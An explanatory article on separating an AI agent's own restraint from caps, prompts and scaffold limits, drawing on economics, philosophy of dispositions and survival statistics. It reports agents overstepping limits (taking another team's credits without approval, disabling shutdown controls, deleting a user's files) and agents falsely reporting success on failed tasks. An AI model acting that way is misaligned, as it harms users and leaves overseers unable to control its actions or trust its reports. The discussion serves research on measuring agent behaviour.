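# Telling an AI Agent's Own Restraint from Imposed Limits in Budget Experiments

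## What does a budget experiment vary, and what is restraint in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, so it can call tools and act over many steps instead of giving a single reply. In a budget experiment, researchers run an agent on the same tasks with different allowances of tokens, steps, time or money, and record how much it uses, how well it does and how each run ends. They usually want to learn how performance grows with the budget, but the same records also bear on why agents often use less than they are allowed. The cause could lie in the trained model, the software around it, the wording of the task or the task itself.

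### The loop and the software around it

A language model only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by connecting it to a computer through software that *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a harness and other writers call a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, and the model writes a request, such as a web search or a command to run. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, usually along with the model's own notes and reasoning. The model then writes again, and this repeats until a stopping criterion is met.

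That criterion may be that the model writes a final answer and requests no further tool, that a counter in the scaffold reaches its maximum, or that a person presses stop. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in every case, so experimenters can't learn much about the model just from the fact that a run was short. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs under the same budget can end at different points, and experimenters have to compare averages over many runs.

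### What a budget counts

Four kinds of budget are common, and each involves a choice about what to count that is easy to miss. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, covers all four.

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token cap can count both or only what the model writes. In a long run these totals differ greatly, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half from tool output. After 20 steps, the model has written 10,000 tokens and read 190,000. A cap of 100,000 tokens would end that run at about the fifteenth step if it counted both, but would allow 200 steps if it counted only what the model writes.

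A step is one call to the model, and is called a turn in the institute's software. A cap on messages is tighter than a cap of the same size on turns, because one turn often produces several messages, including the model's own and the tools' replies. Some experimenters count tool calls instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They argued that the number of tool calls directly limits how much outside information an agent can get, and that a sensible token budget is hard to set in advance for multi-step work.

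Time can mean clock time or working time, which excludes waiting, such as when a model server is overloaded. Under a clock-time limit, a slow server can end a run even though the agent did nothing differently. Monetary cost is calculated from the other counts. Liu and colleagues add the price of the tokens to the cost of each tool's calls, which is the number of calls times the price per call.

They also separate the budget, which is the most the agent may use, from the cost, which is what it did use. If b is the budget for a tool and c is the number of calls the agent makes to it, the experiment requires only that c ≤ b. The coming sections are about runs in which c is less than b, and why that happens.

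A budget is enforced if the scaffold ends the run when the agent reaches it, whether or not the agent knows about it. A budget is stated if the prompt mentions it, whether or not anything enforces it. Many budgets are both. Some are neither stated nor deliberate. For example, on Hercules, a commercial platform for agents, the step limit defaults to 200 if the user leaves it empty.

### Two runs of the same agent

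Suppose an agent has to find out which of a town's three bridges is the oldest, and the scaffold allows 20 tool calls. The agent searches for the town's bridges and opens a local history page that dates two of them. It then searches for the third bridge and opens three more pages, the last of which gives its date. After these six calls, it writes an answer and stops, with 14 calls left. This is a self-stop, meaning that the agent ended the run by its own output while budget remained.

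Now the experimenter sets the cap to four calls. The agent takes the same steps in the same order, but the scaffold ends the run after the fourth call, with the third date still missing and no answer given. The cap was a binding limit, meaning that it ended a run that would otherwise have continued.

In this reference, restraint, or moderation, means doing or using less than the limits allow. The first run was restrained because it used only 30 per cent of its allowance. The second run used less than the first but was not restrained, because it used all of its allowance. Calling a run restrained describes what happened and doesn't imply a cause. The first agent may have had a settled tendency to stop at a plausible answer, or it may have finished the task, since three dates are enough to settle which bridge is oldest.

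Evaluation scores can hide whether an agent stopped by itself or was stopped by a limit. In the institute's software, a run that hits a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", the same score an agent gets for giving up early with a wrong answer. Docker, a software company, makes tools that can run agents under a spending cap. When the cap ends a run, its system logs a separate reason so that operators can tell a stopped run from a completed one.

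### Satisficers, maximizers and agents that count the cost of thinking

The vocabulary for stopping early comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the standard assumption that people rank every possible outcome and pick the best. He saw no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. He described a chooser, now called a satisficer, who sets an "aspiration level" that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones and takes the first option that meets it. For example, a man selling a house decides that $15,000 is enough and accepts the first offer that meets his price, without waiting to see whether someone would pay $25,000. A chess player likewise looks for a good move rather than the best one.

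Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. So even a satisficer might do more under a bigger budget, if the budget made good results easy to find.

A maximizer seeks the best attainable result, net of any costs it counts. It is tempting to think that a maximizer never stops early, and Simon's own appendix shows why that is wrong. Suppose the seller knows the odds of each offer and wants the highest expected price. Then on each day he should accept any offer above a certain figure:

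acceptance price today = expected sale price if he refuses today and chooses optimally from tomorrow on

He can work this out backwards from the last day. Suppose the house is certain to sell for $14,000 that day, and on each earlier day he gets one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On the day before the last, he should accept anything above $14,000 and otherwise wait. If the house is still unsold when that day begins, he can therefore expect to get the average of $14,000, $16,000 and $20,000, or about $16,667. So one day earlier he should turn down $16,000, an offer he would accept the next day.

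To a neighbour, this maximizer looks like a satisficer, because he accepts an offer that meets his minimum and stops with days to spare. But unlike a satisficer's, his minimum depends on how many days are left. This is one reason to vary budgets, since we can't tell from a single run whether an agent has a fixed standard of "enough" or is calculating what waiting is worth.

The resource-rational agent also considers what it loses by thinking. *Pause before action*, a study of human decisions, gives the idea in its simplest form. In its simulations, the benefit of thinking rises quickly and then levels off, while the loss keeps rising in a straight line. The net benefit therefore climbs to a peak and then falls. The agent should stop at the peak, where another second of thought would lose as much as it gains. The idea started in AI research as rational metareasoning, and psychologists borrowed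 it. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players' move times track both what they would gain from more thought and what they would lose by using up the time.

The idea has to be changed to apply to language models. A chess player on a clock loses time by thinking, but a model loses nothing by writing another thousand tokens, which the operator pays for. If a price affects when an agent stops, either the prompt mentioned the price or training somehow built it in, and an experimenter would want to know which.

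Satisficing, or settling for a good-enough option, is not always a mistake. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of work and found that it usually does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows the odds, but can do very well when the odds are unknown. An agent searching the open web mostly doesn't know the odds.

The threshold for "enough" can also lie outside the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that steers a model's output during generation without changing its weights. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above preset thresholds. The whole system satisfices on harmlessness, but the threshold is part of the software, and whoever runs the software can change it.

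### Why the source of restraint matters

According to an old argument about AI risk, an agent that tries to maximize almost anything has reason to acquire resources without end, which brings it into conflict with everyone else. One reply is that trained models are not maximizers.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". One might forecast and plan well for a retailer but never try to manipulate everybody's brains to increase sales, because it has no such pattern of behaviour. She thinks buyers may well prefer these systems, since an agent that maximizes the wrong thing causes problems long before it becomes catastrophic. The blogger titotal (2025), in *How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and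 lazy*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering computation, which is expensive, so developers favour models that get impressive results with little of it. titotal argues that this selects for models that cut corners, which are unlikely to do something as laborious as conquering the world, but expects them to do plenty of harm in other ways.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that training could produce a model that acts lazy, and perhaps even has some real laziness in it. But they predict that this laziness would be superficial and would not last in a system capable of something like curing cancer. A companion page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, argues that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium" because a lazy but clever system could build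 a harder-working one to do its job.

Both sides are arguing about moderation inside the trained model, and a cap of 200 steps is not part of the model. An operator can raise the cap in a settings menu, and has a commercial reason to do so whenever long jobs keep hitting it. If today's agents look moderate because of caps, their moderation may disappear as the caps go up, and it doesn't support Grace and titotal's case. If agents still stop early when the cap is far higher than they need, there is at least something to explain in the model, the prompt or the task. Even that result would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which concerns systems much more capable than the ones in the experiments.

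Budget experiments also leave a gap because they measure how many resources an agent uses, while the risk argument is about what the agent does. Fortune (2026) reported an investor's account of an agent, running on an OpenAI model, that deleted nearly all the files on his Mac. Deleting files takes very few steps, so an agent can use few resources and still act recklessly.

### The rival explanations

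People readily put restraint down to the model. Fortune also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She concluded in April 2026 that the tool had become "lazy", partly because it broke off its reasoning early. But Claude Code is a model together with a scaffold, and a change to either could produce that. When an agent does less than it might, at least seven explanations are available:

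- An enforced limit ended the run, and the agent would otherwise have gone on.
- A scaffold default ended it, such as a step cap that nobody in the experiment chose, or a rule that treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer.
- A stated limit changed what the agent did, as when the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) answered at the deadline they had read about.
- The agent had reached its capability ceiling, the point beyond which more budget no longer improves what it can achieve in that setup.
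- Training left a habit of finishing within a certain length, whatever the present task needs.
- Elicitation was weak, so that the prompt or the tools failed to bring out persistence of which the model is capable.
- The model has a disposition to settle for enough: across some range of conditions it stops once a result is good enough, although it could go on and do better.

Several of these can apply at once, and the tightest one then hides the effects of the others. For example, training might give an agent a habit of stopping after about 30 steps, while its prompt mentions a limit of 25 and its scaffold has a default cap of 40. The agent stops at step 24. An experimenter who raises the cap from 40 to 400 sees no change and may conclude that the model is moderate by nature. Deleting the sentence about the limit from the prompt would have moved the stop to about step 30, where the habit takes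 over, and the cap would still have had no effect. Whether such a habit is the model's own restraint or another limit that somebody imposed earlier depends on what "own" means.

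## When does restraint count as the model's own?

A model's weights produce behavior only when software runs them on a prompt. So "the model's own restraint" could mean a tendency of the weights alone, of the weights with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every task), or of the whole deployed system, including its caps and checks.

### One agent, three answers

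Suppose a company sells a research agent, and a customer asks it for the building dates of all sixty bridges in a county. If an engineer gives the model only this request and a generous cap, it makes about 90 searches and finds every date. With the company's system prompt, which includes an instruction to keep research brief and inexpensive, the same model stops after 15 searches with a partial list. But the finished product also has a checker that sends incomplete lists back with an instruction to continue, so the customer gets all sixty dates, again after about 90 searches.

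On this job, the weights alone show no restraint, the weights with the system prompt show a lot, and the product shows none. All three findings are correct, so the claim that "the agent is restrained" is incomplete unless it is clear which of the three "the agent" refers to.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, make the same point about a pile of uranium above critical mass. Boron rods hang beside the pile, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them in when radiation rises. The uranium is always disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not. Similarly, weights that would keep searching for a thousand steps can be part of a system that never takes more than 40.

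Handfield and Bird also warn that we need a reason to treat one part of a thing as the part that counts. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't add longer numbers, although its processor could. We would need a reason to say that the processor alone, rather than the processor with its memory, settles what the calculator is disposed to do. For AI agents, the reason has to come from what we want to predict. The customer only needs to know about the product. A second company that licenses the same model and writes its own prompt needs to know about the weights. So does anyone following Grace's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, since the same weights may end up in many products with different caps.

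"The weights alone" is still an idealization, because a model needs some text to respond to. In practice, the phrase means whatever stays the same when prompts and scaffolds vary.

### Claims about what would happen

Calling a glass fragile is a claim about what would happen if somebody struck it, and a glass can be fragile all its life without breaking. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states the traditional account, the simple conditional analysis, as follows:

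x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if, were x to undergo s, x would give r.

For an agent, the stimulus might be "a task with a plausible answer in hand and budget to spare", and the response "writes the answer and stops". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts everyday terms like "fragile" with explicit ones like "disposed to break when struck". "Lazy", which Laurenzo called Claude Code, also leaves out the stimulus and response. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model is lazy because one is thinking of short questions and the other of day-long programming jobs.

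Agents also vary from run to run, which the simple analysis doesn't allow for. The encyclopedia describes an account by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman that fits agents better. On this account, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. This also lets us compare models. If one model stops early in 70 per cent of runs across twenty prompts and another in 40 per cent, the first is more disposed to stop early. Critics object that nobody knows how to count or weight all the possible cases. An experimenter avoids this problem by choosing the twenty prompts, but then the result holds only for prompts like those.

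Philosophers also dispute whether dispositions depend only on the thing itself. The encyclopedia gives Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that opens his front door. If he changes the lock, the key no longer opens the door, although nothing about the key has changed. Restraint is similar, because a model that usually stops at about step 25 is restrained under a cap of 40 and unrestrained under a cap of 20. The tendency to stop at about step 25 might still belong to the model, and experimenters should describe it without mentioning the cap.

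### Masks, finks and caps

Lewis rejects the simple analysis because of cases, first raised by C. B. Martin, in which the stimulus itself removes the disposition. In Lewis's version, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it stop being fragile, so it won't break. Until then, it is exactly like every other glass off the production line, and they are fragile. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material does for a glass in a box. Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference with a fire in a fireplace. A sprinkler that douses the fire when it overheats is a fink, because the fire loses its power to burn the house down. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire is as strong as before but can't spread.

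An enforced cap is like the steel plates. It masks the agent's persistence but doesn't remove it. When the scaffold ends a run at step 40, the weights are unchanged, and another call to the model would have produced another search.

A scaffold can also contain something closer to a fink. Suppose it adds the line "wrap up now" to the prompt whenever a run gets long. A long task would have brought out the agent's persistence, and it also triggers the line. The weights would have kept going with their original prompt, but the prompt has changed by the time persistence is needed. An experimenter would never see this if they tested only short tasks, and if they tested only long ones, they might conclude that the agent never had any persistence.

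Caps can also make an agent look moderate when it isn't. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam, who hears a styrofoam dish being struck and comes to tear it apart. Few people would call the dish fragile, because fragile things break by a more direct process. By contrast, HIV counts as a lethal virus even though other infections do the killing. Which process matters depends on the concept. An operator worried about the bill only needs runs to end, so a cap works as well as a moderate model. But a claim about the model's restraint requires that the agent ended the run itself.

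Another of Lewis's characters, Willie, is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, since it rests on the brother's own properties. He holds that, in general, exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Developers can apply this principle by copying a model's weights exactly and running the copy under a different cap. If the copy runs on and on, the restraint seen in the original run belonged to the scaffold.

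Not everyone accepts Lewis's description of these cases. According to the encyclopedia, Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass in packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, rather than simply when struck. Lewis himself suspects that the choice between this description and one that uses masks may be only a matter of "book-keeping". That is probably true for capped agents, because "disposed to go on, but masked by the cap" and "disposed to go on when there is no cap" lead to the same prediction, as long as the experimenter records the condition.

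The distinction matters more when the interference is inside the thing itself. Suppose training left a model with a habit of stopping at about step 30, even on tasks it could finish in 60. We could call it a persistent model with a built-in mask, or a model that isn't persistent. Handfield and Bird would choose the second description, because they think a thing with a lasting internal interference lacks the disposition. They compare Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, with Jim, whose body makes lactase. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, whereas Jim isn't intolerant.

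Others disagree. The philosopher Randolph Clarke describes a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object, and holds that the man is still strong (discussed in Kittle 2015). Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept built-in ones.

Under either description, the model currently stops at about step 30, but each would lead an experimenter to look for something different. If persistence is present but blocked, a better prompt or a little more training might bring it out, which is the purpose of elicitation.

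Handfield and Bird also consider Michael Fara's suggestion that a disposition can survive temporary interference. Someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons still has that disposition after drinking milk to prevent the ache, but not after an operation that cures the condition. A system prompt is like the milk because it lasts for one run, while further training is more like the operation.

### Where a habit came from

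A habit of stopping at step 30 can be the model's own even if a cap during training put it there. It is the model's own if it is in the weights and still appears after the experimenter has removed the cap and every mention of it. Every tendency of a trained model came from training, so if that origin ruled a habit out, the model would have no tendencies of its own. Similarly, Lewis notes that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. The resulting toughness is a property of the joint, even though the glass-blower produced it.

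The origin does matter for predicting how far the habit extends. If no training run went past 30 steps, training never tested what the model does at step 300. The habit might hold there, or it might disappear once a task looks unlike anything in training. We can then say that the model is disposed to stop early on familiar tasks, but nobody knows what it is disposed to do on much longer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that trained laziness won't last is about those longer tasks.

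The cause of a behavior can also change while the behavior stays the same. Lewis imagines a glass that, when struck, loses the property that made it fragile and immediately gains a different one that also makes it fragile. The glass still breaks, but for a new reason. Similarly, an agent might stop at step 25 on easy tasks because it judges its answer good enough, and at step 25 on hard tasks because it has no other approaches to try. Stopping consistently at the same step is therefore weak evidence of a single disposition.

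### Measuring propensities apart from capabilities

An agent that stops early may be unable to do more, or able but not inclined to, and most tests don't separate the two. They produce a single score, which people read as capability. The standard statistical model of such scores, from item response theory, assumes that more ability always helps:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

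Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ = b, the chance is one half.

Tendencies don't work like this, because too much can be as bad as too little. An agent with too little persistence leaves the third bridge undated, and one with too much keeps checking until it hits the cap without having answered. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit L and an upper limit U, between which a propensity has to lie:

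P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity. The first σ term falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second when it is too high. The constant A raises the peak to exactly 1 at the middle of the interval. Replacing a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width, makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, so that the chance stays near one half at both limits. If U goes to infinity, no value of θ is too high, and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

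The example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the limits are −3 and 1. A reckless system, below −3, takes the chance of $500, and a timid one, above 1, takes the $10. With a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 100 per cent at −1, about 54 per cent at either limit and 17 per cent at 2.

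Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four dimensions:

- preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- introversion against extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge

For each they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability shouldn't affect the result, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits. Then they ran twelve models with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that ranged from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other.

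The results show how the weights alone differ from the weights with a prompt. With no system prompt, the models' scores varied widely. On risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extremely risk-seeking, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10. But graded prompts moved most models up and down the scale, with correlations of 0.9 or more between the level requested and the level measured (0.95 for Llama 3.2). A few models followed the prompts less closely, such as one version of Qwen 3, at 0.41 on risk. A default score is therefore only one point on a curve, and an experimenter who wants to describe the weights needs to measure the rest of it.

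Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that knowing which propensities a task calls for slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when the predictor had not seen the benchmark before. When it had, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. They expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but did not test any.

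In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. These include temporal discounting (valuing rewards less the later they come), conscientiousness, need for achievement and two scales for power. So far they have checked only whether a second model, reading each question afresh, recovers the interval it was written for. The second model's interval matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. They have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, and none of its scales is about when to stop.

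### Restraint in effort and restraint in aims

An agent can show restraint in how much work it does or in what it tries to acquire. The second kind, such as not acquiring money, access or control beyond what the task permits, matters most in arguments about AI risk. Measuring it requires a situation in which the agent could acquire such things.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven such situations, each a piece of office work on a simulated computer. In one, a cloud service will slow down unless the agent covers a budget shortfall. It can cut usage or request an extension, as the rules require, or it can take credits from another team without approval. Other tasks offer a chance to use a more privileged account or disable a shutdown control. Each task came in eight versions. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official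 route worked. In the other seven, the agent was told it was being watched, the rule was vague, the stakes were higher, there was an existential threat, the shortcut was permitted, the shortcut was permitted but useless, or the official route was blocked. Ten models did every version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17 per cent of their runs, and together accounted for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, though zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

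Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Higher stakes made no difference. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless cut the rate by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the agents mostly took resources to finish the job, with little sign that they wanted resources for their own sake. Consistent with this, the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases that a transcript review confirmed as shortcuts for the task.

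The prompt mattered here too. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked version with the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. So even restraint in aims can belong more to the combination of weights and prompt than to the weights alone. All the tasks were short and used one simple scaffold, so the rates could differ in other settings.

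Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task. He told agents built on six models that they could do what they wanted, gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator, and ran each model three times for ten cycles. The agents stayed active, and the models averaged between 45,000 and 83,000 characters of responses per run. GPT-5 and o3 always gave themselves projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized about its own nature. In none of the 18 runs did an agent ask for more capabilities or try to keep itself running after the session. One o3 agent wrote a simulation it could not run and checked the code by reasoning through it.

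The agents made no requests, which is modest evidence of restraint in aims because they could have asked the operator. They also didn't try to persist, but this is weaker evidence because a memory and a message tool gave them few ways to try. The runs provide no evidence about whether the agents would stop on their own, because the scaffold restarted the agent after every cycle and ended the run after the tenth.

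A budget experiment can't measure restraint in aims. One agent might be willing to take another team's credits if it needed them, while a second agent never would. Both could stop after the same six calls when asked which of the three bridges is oldest. That task gives neither agent a reason to take credits, so the early stop is equally likely from either and isn't evidence that we have the harmless one.

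In some tasks, a preference for low effort could even make an agent more likely to overreach. After cutting usage, an agent running on GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short, and it completed its task by taking them from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

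## What can raising a limit reveal by itself?

Suppose an experimenter raises an agent's hidden cap from 20 tool calls to 50 and changes nothing else. Some runs that used to end at call 20 will now go further, and the experimenter will learn more about when the agent stops. But agents with different reasons for stopping can respond to the new cap in the same way.

### Runs that end before the agent stops

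Let T be the step at which the agent would end a run by itself, and let B be the cap. T varies from run to run, so what we want to know is its distribution, which we can write as S(t), the share of runs in which T is greater than t. The experimenter never sees T in every run. Each run yields only two facts:

Z = min(T, B), the step at which the run ended

Δ = 1 if T ≤ B, so that the agent stopped itself, and Δ = 0 if the cap ended the run

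*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes agent runs with the same pair, except that its T is the step at which success or failure becomes settled. Statisticians call a run with Δ = 0 censored, meaning we know only that T is greater than B. Similarly, if patients are still alive when a five-year medical trial ends, we know only that they lived longer than five years.

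Suppose 100 runs have a cap of 20, and the agent stops itself in 40 of them. Then S(20) is 0.6, and the records also give S(t) for every earlier step. They contain nothing about later steps. The other 60 runs might have stopped at step 21 or gone on for a thousand. Now the experimenter does another 100 runs with a cap of 50. Again 40 stop by step 20, another 30 stop between steps 21 and 50, and 30 hit the cap. The standard way to combine the two groups is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which multiplies the shares of runs that survive each stretch and counts only the runs still under observation when the stretch begins:

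S(50) = (1 − 80/200) × (1 − 30/60) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

So raising the cap revealed more of the distribution. Further increases will keep doing so until the cap is high enough that the agent ends every run itself.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this analysis to 84,540 runs on eight models, including older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Their task copied the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one point and end the run, or wait for two points at the end. Agents took the early point in 17.6 per cent of runs, and the remaining 82.4 per cent are censored at step 20. Raising the limit to 40 steps would change the agent's decision as well as extend the observation period, because the agent would have to wait twice as long for its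 two points.

### When the cap and the stop are related

The Kaplan-Meier calculation assumes that the 60 runs cut off at step 20 would have continued like the 60 that were allowed more steps. That holds if T doesn't depend on B. An experimenter can arrange this by assigning caps at random and hiding them from the agent.

If the agent knows its cap, there may be no single T, because raising the cap can change the quantity the experimenter is trying to measure. An agent might plan to use 80 per cent of whatever limit it is told, so that it stops at step 16 under a cap of 20 and at step 40 under a cap of 50. The agent ends every run itself, so no run is censored and the data look ideal. But someone who pooled equal numbers of runs from each cap would conclude that the agent stops at step 16 half the time and at step 40 half the time, even though it is perfectly predictable under either cap.

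Comparing groups with high and low caps partly tests whether T depends on B. If it doesn't, both groups should show the same share of self-stops at every step below the lower cap. In the example, one group has finished entirely by step 16 and the other has not begun to stop, so the agent must be responding to the cap. Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence that T doesn't depend on B, because a small response takes many runs to detect.

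T and B can also be related because of how experimenters choose caps. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 tasks, each to get a published research project's software running on a bare machine. It allowed between 10 and 60 minutes per task, depending on how complex the setup was and how long its commands took. Slower tasks therefore had looser caps, so T and B would probably rise together across the benchmark even if no agent tracked the time. Comparing different caps on the same task avoids this problem. Raghu and colleagues accordingly require only that T and B be independent given the task. They say that fixed step budgets meet this condition, but that a monitor that stops runs that look likely to fail does not.

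When such a monitor ends runs early, the records can't show how many the agent would have stopped itself. Suppose the monitor ends 50 of 100 runs at step 10, before the agent has stopped any, and the agent then stops 25 of the remaining 50 by step 20. Without the monitor, the agent could have stopped anywhere from 25 to 75 of the 100 runs by step 20, and the records would be identical. The number is about 50 if the monitor chose runs at random, 75 if it ended exactly the runs in which the agent was about to give up, and 25 if it ended only runs that would have gone on much longer.

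Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved a general result of this kind about causes of death. In his model, each animal has a potential age of death for each disease, and we observe only the earliest. He showed that for any set of such records, however the diseases are related, some set of independent potential ages would produce the same records. So even with unlimited records, we can't tell whether the causes are independent. A good fit from a model that assumes independence doesn't confirm the assumption, because some such model always fits.

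The error can be large. Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death, where the chance of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂)

The last term makes the two causes dependent. If the first were the only cause, the chance of living past age 5 would be exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. Even with perfect records, a researcher who assumed independence would calculate it as exp(−0.1t − 0.05t²), or 17 per cent at age 5. For an agent, the first cause could be its own decision to stop and the second a monitor stopping it. The researcher would then think the agent much quicker to stop on its own than it is.

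Extra assumptions can make the potential times recoverable despite the theorem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which background variables do this, in models where those variables either multiply the rate of stopping or stretch the time scale. Task difficulty might be such a variable for agents, but we would have to assume that it works in one of these ways. Experimenters on agents have an easier option, unavailable to doctors, of switching the monitor off and running the same task again.

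### Three agents that stop at the same call

Now suppose all of this goes well, and the experimenter knows exactly when the agent stops. The reason can still be unclear. Let the quality of an agent's answer after t tool calls be

q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The constant τ is the number of calls needed to reach 63 per cent of the best possible quality, so a slower task has a larger τ. This example uses τ = 20 and compares three agents.

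The cost-weigher is a resource-rational agent that values a perfect answer at k and counts a cost of c for each call, so it maximizes k × q(t) − c × t. This peaks where the gain from another call, (k/τ) × exp(−t/τ), equals c. Solving for t gives

t = τ ln(k/(cτ))

With stakes k = 1 and cost c = 0.01, this is 20 × ln 5, or about 32 calls, and the quality at that point is 0.8. The satisficer ignores costs and stops when quality reaches 0.8, which also takes about 32 calls. The third agent stops after 32 calls out of habit, whatever the task.

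A hidden cap of 20 ends all three agents' runs at call 20, with a quality of 0.63. With a cap of 50, all three stop at call 32, and a cap of 500 gives the same result. No choice of cap can tell the agents apart, but changing the task or the stakes can, as the table shows. Each entry is the number of calls in the run, rounded.

| Condition | Cost-weigher | Satisficer | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
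| τ = 20, cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| τ = 20, cap of 50 or 500 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Stakes doubled, τ = 20, cap of 500 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Slower task, τ = 40, cap of 500 | 37 | 64 | 32 |
| Very slow task, τ = 80, cap of 500 | 18 | 129 | 32 |

Doubling the stakes changes only the cost-weigher's behavior. Making the task slower affects the satisficer most, because it then needs twice as many calls to reach the same quality. The cost-weigher does slightly more work at τ = 40 but much less at τ = 80, where most calls are no longer worth making. Above τ = 100, it wouldn't start.

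The cap still has to be loose for every agent in every condition. A cap of 50 is loose for all three at τ = 20, but at τ = 40 it would cut off the satisficer 14 calls early. Smaller changes also take more runs to detect. If the number of calls varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, an experimenter needs roughly 80 runs per condition to reliably detect a shift from 32 calls to 37, but only about ten to detect a shift from 32 to 46.

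These predictions rest on several assumptions:

- The agent doesn't know the cap.
- The agent notices the change in stakes, and its cost per call stays the same.
- The satisficer's threshold stays at 0.8. Simon expected aspirations to fall when good options are hard to find, in which case the satisficer would stop before call 64 on the slower task.
- The agent with the habit counts calls, and not tokens or minutes.
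- The cost-weigher and the satisficer can judge their own progress.

The last assumption is doubtful for current agents. Wang and colleagues found 102 failed runs in which the agent stopped by itself, and in 60 of these it wrote a report claiming success. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex had to prepare a machine to reproduce an experiment on fine-tuning a language model. It tested one part of the software on a toy model, reported success when the test passed, and stopped. The real experiment then failed because a package was missing.

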